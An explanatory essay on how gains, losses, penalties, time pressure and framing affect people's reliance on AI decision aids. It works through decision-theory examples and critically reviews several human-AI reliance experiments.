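Many experiments pay the same for a right answer whether participants work it out themselves or copy it from the aid. Suppose the aid is right with probability *p* and the person with probability *q*, and let *v* be the subjective value of an outcome. Following the aid is then worth p × v(right) + (1 − p) × v(wrong), and working alone is worth the same with *q* in place of *p*. The difference is:

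(p − q) × [v(right) − v(wrong)]

The part in square brackets is positive, because a right answer is always better than a wrong one. Following the aid is therefore the better choice whenever *p* is larger than *q*. Loss aversion can make the bracketed part larger, but not negative. Someone who thinks the aid is right 75% of the time, and that they themselves are right 65% of the time, should follow the aid whether they could win a dollar or lose one.

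*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also looks at reliance in terms of payoffs. It compares people's results with those of a rational decision-maker instead of counting how often they accept advice.

Losses can change the choice only if people care about something besides the payoffs, possibly the effort of checking the advice. Checking is more worthwhile when mistakes are worse, and loss aversion makes a mistake feel worse, so people who could lose a dollar should check more than people who could win one. They should then follow wrong advice less often and right advice more often, with no obvious change in how often they follow the aid overall.

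Regret could make people rely less on an aid, because a person may feel worse about losing money after giving up a right answer than after sticking to a wrong one. Fear of blame can also reduce reliance, or increase it where people have to justify overriding the aid. Some people also dislike unknown odds. They may know from experience that they are right 65% of the time, but know only that the aid is right somewhere between 50% and 90% of the time. They might then prefer their own answer, even though the middle of the aid's range is 70%.

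### When relying on the aid is the riskier choice

Losses can matter more directly when working alone and using the aid carry different risks. For example, a workshop might spend $20 on extra labour to do a job by hand, or use a machine that is equally likely to add no cost or to ruin $40 worth of material. The average loss is $20 either way. A second workshop might earn $20 from a job done by hand, or use a machine that is equally likely to earn it $40 or nothing.

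To see what prospect theory predicts, suppose a gain of *x* dollars has a subjective value of √x and a loss of *x* dollars has a value of −2√x. This invented curve has the three features Tversky and Kahneman describe.

| | By hand | With the machine | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | √20 = 4.5 | 0.5 × √40 = 3.2 | By hand |
| Losses | −2 × √20 = −8.9 | 0.5 × (−2 × √40) = −6.3 | The machine |

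An experimenter could produce both results by changing only how the choice is described. If someone receives $40 at the start, losing $20 leaves them with $20, and a 50% chance of losing $40 leaves them with either $40 or nothing. These are the same final amounts as in the second workshop.

The prediction is about risk, though, and the aid is not always the riskier choice. If using the aid always cost $20 and working by hand was a gamble, thinking about losses would make people more likely to work by hand.

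Prospect theory also holds that people give small probabilities too much weight. A machine that causes $1,000 of damage once in 50 jobs has an average loss of $20 per job too, but people who give that 2% chance too much weight may prefer to pay the certain $20, just as they might buy insurance. Automation in dangerous work is often more like this machine than like a coin toss, so the prospect of a disaster could make people avoid an aid where designers most want them to use it.

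### Larger losses and loss framing

Loss framing means describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. Making people stand to lose more is a different change, because it alters the outcomes themselves. Separating the two effects takes four groups:

| At stake | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | Start with $40, earn $10 for passing | Start with $50, lose $10 for failing |
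| $40 | Start with $10, earn $40 for passing | Start with $50, lose $40 for failing |

Everyone in the top row ends up with $50 or $40, and everyone in the bottom row with $50 or $10. Comparing the two groups within a row tests the effect of framing, and comparing the two within a column tests the effect of the stakes.

The air defence experiment by Satterfield and her colleagues compared only people who could lose $10 with people who could lose $40. Those who could lose $40 intervened more, but they might have intervened just as much to win $40. The result is evidence that the size of the stakes matters, and loss aversion is only one possible explanation for it.

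### A penalty for wrong answers

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested a financial penalty and a time limit. They asked 302 US crowdworkers to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people usually get right only about 55% of the time.

After two practice reviews, each participant judged 24 more without learning whether their answers were right. For each review, they answered, saw the AI's answer and then answered again. The AI was a simple text classifier that was right on 86% of its test reviews. However, the researchers chose reviews so that its advice was right exactly half the time, and they didn't tell participants how accurate it was.

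Participants judged eight reviews under each of three conditions, in random order:

| Condition | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Earn $0.50 | No change |
| Penalty | Earn $0.50 | Lose $0.80 |
| Time limit | Earn $0.50 if within 30 seconds | No change |

The AI gave no explanation to 99 of the participants. Another 102 saw the review with highlights showing which answer the classifier associated with each word, and 101 read a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so it could have defended either one.

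Haduong and Smith used two measures of reliance. Correct switching is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI is right. Correct resistance is how often people keep their first answer when it was right and the AI is wrong. Higher scores are better on both. Because each review had only two possible answers, correct switching is 100% minus the under-reliance score in *Adjust for Trust*, and correct resistance is 100% minus the over-reliance score.

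The researchers expected the penalty to improve people's use of the advice. Instead, correct resistance fell by 6% among people who saw no explanation and by 8% among those who read ChatGPT's explanation. Correct switching also fell by 5% in the ChatGPT group. Among people who saw highlighted words, the penalty seemed to increase correct switching and left correct resistance unchanged.

Mainly, people became worse at telling right advice from wrong, while their overall reliance on the AI rose only slightly. If the figures are percentage points, the ChatGPT group switched to wrong advice 8 points more often and to right advice 5 points less often. Disagreements in which the AI was right were about as common as those in which it was wrong, so the overall switch rate rose by only about 1.5 points.

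The penalty did seem to make people more careful, as the effort argument predicts. On average, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice than in the baseline condition. But extra effort helps only if people can find something that separates real reviews from fake ones, and several participants said they had guessed because they couldn't tell the two apart.

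### Rushing under the time limit

The time limit had the strongest effect. In the ChatGPT group, it significantly lowered both correct switching (p = 0.009) and correct resistance (p = 0.003). Participants hurried more than the 30-second limit required, taking about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 in the other conditions. One participant wrote that in the timed cases they "just went with" the AI's decision.

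Haduong and Smith suggest that the time limit stressed people and made them rely more on the AI. Greater reliance would explain why correct resistance fell, but it should have raised correct switching, which also fell. Hurried people may have been less able to judge when to switch. The researchers didn't measure stress, so it is unclear whether people felt anxious or just read less of each review.

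### How firm the results are

The paper's appendix reports the 8% fall in correct resistance in the ChatGPT group as significant (p = 0.008, or 0.016 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not the 6% fall among people who saw no explanation. The correction seems to cover only the three comparisons between conditions for one measure in one group. Applying the same method to all 18 comparisons, across two measures and three groups, raises the p-value for the 8% fall under the penalty to about 0.14, and the smallest p-value, for the time limit, to about 0.05.

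This correction may be too strict for the time-limit result, because Haduong and Smith had predicted that result. They had predicted the opposite effect for the penalty, so the penalty result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Each score also depends on very few answers. The AI was wrong on four of the eight reviews in each condition, and people's first answers were right about half the time, so correct resistance is measured on about two reviews per person. If the true rate of correct resistance were 70%, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two conditions by about 4.6 points in a group of 100, and a fall of 6 points is not much larger than that.

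The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the results of all three groups. It links pressure to lower correct resistance (−0.17 on a logarithmic scale, with a 94% interval from −0.33 to −0.02) and shows no clear link with correct switching. But the model has a single term for pressure, which combines the penalty with the time limit, so the time limit could account for most or all of the link with resistance. Also, someone who resisted none of the wrong advice scores zero, which has no logarithm. The researchers must have adjusted such scores somehow, and the choice of adjustment can affect the result.

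In the model, people who trusted the AI adviser more made fewer correct switches and resisted wrong advice more often, the opposite of what trust should do. The trust scores may have been coded backwards, or people may have changed their view of the adviser before they answered the questionnaire at the end.

People who were more averse to risk made fewer correct switches. The payoffs don't explain this, because keeping one's own answer was no safer than switching. The two measures of risk aversion also disagreed, with one classing 65% of participants as risk-loving and the other classing 70% as risk-averse.

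Accuracy scores could have shown whether the penalty hurt people's final decisions, but the appendix gives identical figures for all three explanation groups. That conflicts with the paper's finding that the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate than the others, so at least some of the figures must be wrong.

Even a firm result wouldn't isolate the effect of loss framing, because the penalty also raised the stakes. A right answer was worth $0.50 more than a wrong one in the baseline condition and $1.30 more with the penalty. Someone who got 55% right would earn an average of 27.5 cents per review in the baseline condition. Under the penalty, that person would lose an average of 8.5 cents and would need to get about 62% right to break even.

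To test framing alone, researchers could pay one group $1.30 for each right answer and give the other group $1.30 before each review, then take it back if they got the review wrong. They would also need to avoid making up participants' losses afterward. Haduong and Smith topped up everyone's pay to at least $20 an hour, so the penalty may have cost the least accurate participants little or nothing.

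Changing what people are paid for might affect reliance more than penalizing errors. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that badly aligned incentives in the usual design of AI-assisted tasks encourage overreliance. In its experiment, dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved performance, while static incentives led people to pursue the reward at the expense of the task.

### Gains and losses with an AI helper

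Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices with an AI Teammate*, varied the framing without raising the stakes. They analysed data from 397 people who adjusted two dials, each with 24 settings, to find the highest-scoring of 576 combinations. Participants did two puzzles alone and then two with an AI that controlled one of the dials.

Some participants saw positive scores and tried to gain as many points as possible, while the others saw negative scores and tried to lose as few as possible. The scores spanned 33 points in both conditions, so finding a better combination was worth the same number of points.

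When working with the AI, people in the loss group tested about 20 fewer combinations than they had alone, compared with 6 fewer in the gain group. The loss group's total score, which averaged around 3.7 after an adjustment for difficulty, fell by 0.19 (p < 0.001), while the gain group's score hardly changed. One sentence in the paper describes the loss group as doing better, which contradicts the paper's own averages. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people in the loss group trusted the AI too much.

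Another possible explanation is that the loss group had more room to cut back, because it had tested more combinations when working alone. For example, the loss group might have tested 50 alone and 30 with the AI, while the gain group tested 36 alone and 30 with the AI. These figures are invented, but they fit the reported changes and are close to the overall averages of 43 alone and 30 with the AI. In that case, both groups would have worked equally hard with the AI, and loss framing would have affected only how hard people worked without it.

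Everyone also did the puzzles alone first, so people who worked hardest at the start may have been more tired when they started working with the AI. Nobody could reject the AI's settings or turn it off. In this experiment, loss framing changed how much people reduced their own effort, which is related to reliance but is not the same as accepting advice.

### Framing the aid instead of the outcome

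Some studies use "framing" for something other than gains and losses. Bisantz and Seong's conference paper *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000) and their 2001 journal article both have "different framing conditions" in their full titles. The experiment tested how the cause of an aid's failure affects people's trust in it and use of it, so it is closer to the research on blame than to prospect theory.

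Lacson, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) studied attribute framing and goal framing. Attribute framing describes the same fact in a positive or negative way, such as calling an aid right in 80% of cases or wrong in 20%. Goal framing stresses either what is gained by acting or what is lost by not acting. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) examined how the framing of an automated driving system's reliability affects trust.

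Attribute framing could change reliance even when the payoffs are equal. If drivers hear that a system is wrong in 20% of cases, rather than right in 80%, they may think more about its errors and expect it to do worse. That would lower *p* in the formula, their estimate of how well the aid performs, without changing how much they mind losing.

In practice, people often know more about a decision than a one-sentence description tells them. *Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) tested framing in a simulated hiring process with AI recommendations and suggests that framing may not matter much when decision-makers have other information. It also cites a 2012 experiment by Huerta and colleagues in which the effect of framing on reliance seemed to depend on culture.

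With a chatbot, the user's wording might also change the advice. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) studies this by giving language models equivalent questions, such as one that states an action's chance of success and another that states its chance of failure. If the wording affects the answer, a worried person who asks about the chance of failure could receive more cautious advice than a calm person who asks about the chance of success. An experimenter who recorded only the two people's actions would then see a difference, even if both had followed the AI's advice.
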